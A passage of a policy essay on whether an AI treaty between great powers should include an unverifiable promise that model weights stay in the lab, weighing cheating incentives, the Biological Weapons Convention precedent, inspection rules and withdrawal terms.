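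Only legal changes and insiders can do much to reveal that the host has taken weights out of the lab, and the host can obstruct both. Negotiators therefore have to decide whether to include any promise that weights will stay in the lab.

### Is an unverifiable promise worth making?

A state that cheats without being caught gains an advantage over one that keeps its word. In a simple model, cheating pays if

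gain > chance of detection × penalty.

To deter a government that weighs gains against risks, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain if the chance of detection is 5 percent, and more than twice the gain if the chance is 50 percent. But the penalty may be small. Finke argues that if great powers cannot halt each other's AI development, they will comply mainly to protect their reputations, and that the value of those reputations is uncertain. A government that copies a domestic company's model may not lose much respect abroad. The agreement would also restrain the United States more than China, because secrets are less likely to come out in China.

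The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons program while the United States had given up its own. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. The convention had not prevented cheating, but it gave those governments a legal basis for pressing Moscow once they had evidence. American and British experts visited some of the sites in 1991, and Russia's president admitted the program the following year.

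A treaty promise to keep weights within the lab would also make an illegal copy less useful. Los Alamos can let many scientists use o3 because its copy is legal. A government with an illegal copy would have to restrict it to a few trusted people, and could not openly hire staff or order new versions. Officials who opposed obtaining the weights could cite the treaty, as could a lab that wanted to refuse an informal request for them.

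Other states would also have grounds to complain before they had proof. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification, which can lead to closer inspections, a temporary pause of the suspect's chip clusters, or partial penalties. If the treaty allowed the host to have a copy, the host could reply that its copies did not concern other states.

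The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, but only if its council approves them unanimously. The council's first members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. A treaty that relied on complaints about model weights would need a different approval rule.

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on what an honest state would lose if the other side cheated. If its security rests on chip and training limits that it can check, a broken promise about weights will do limited damage, and the promise is worth having because it makes cheating harder. If it accepts weaker limits because it trusts the promise, it is taking a serious risk. Negotiators could test for this risk by asking whether they would still want the treaty if they knew the other government had copied its labs' weights before signing.

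They would also need a way to leave the agreement or suspend parts of it. Finke recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data center. But a government that has copied a model can start using it the same day, so a state that discovered the copy would want the right to suspend its own promise about weights immediately.
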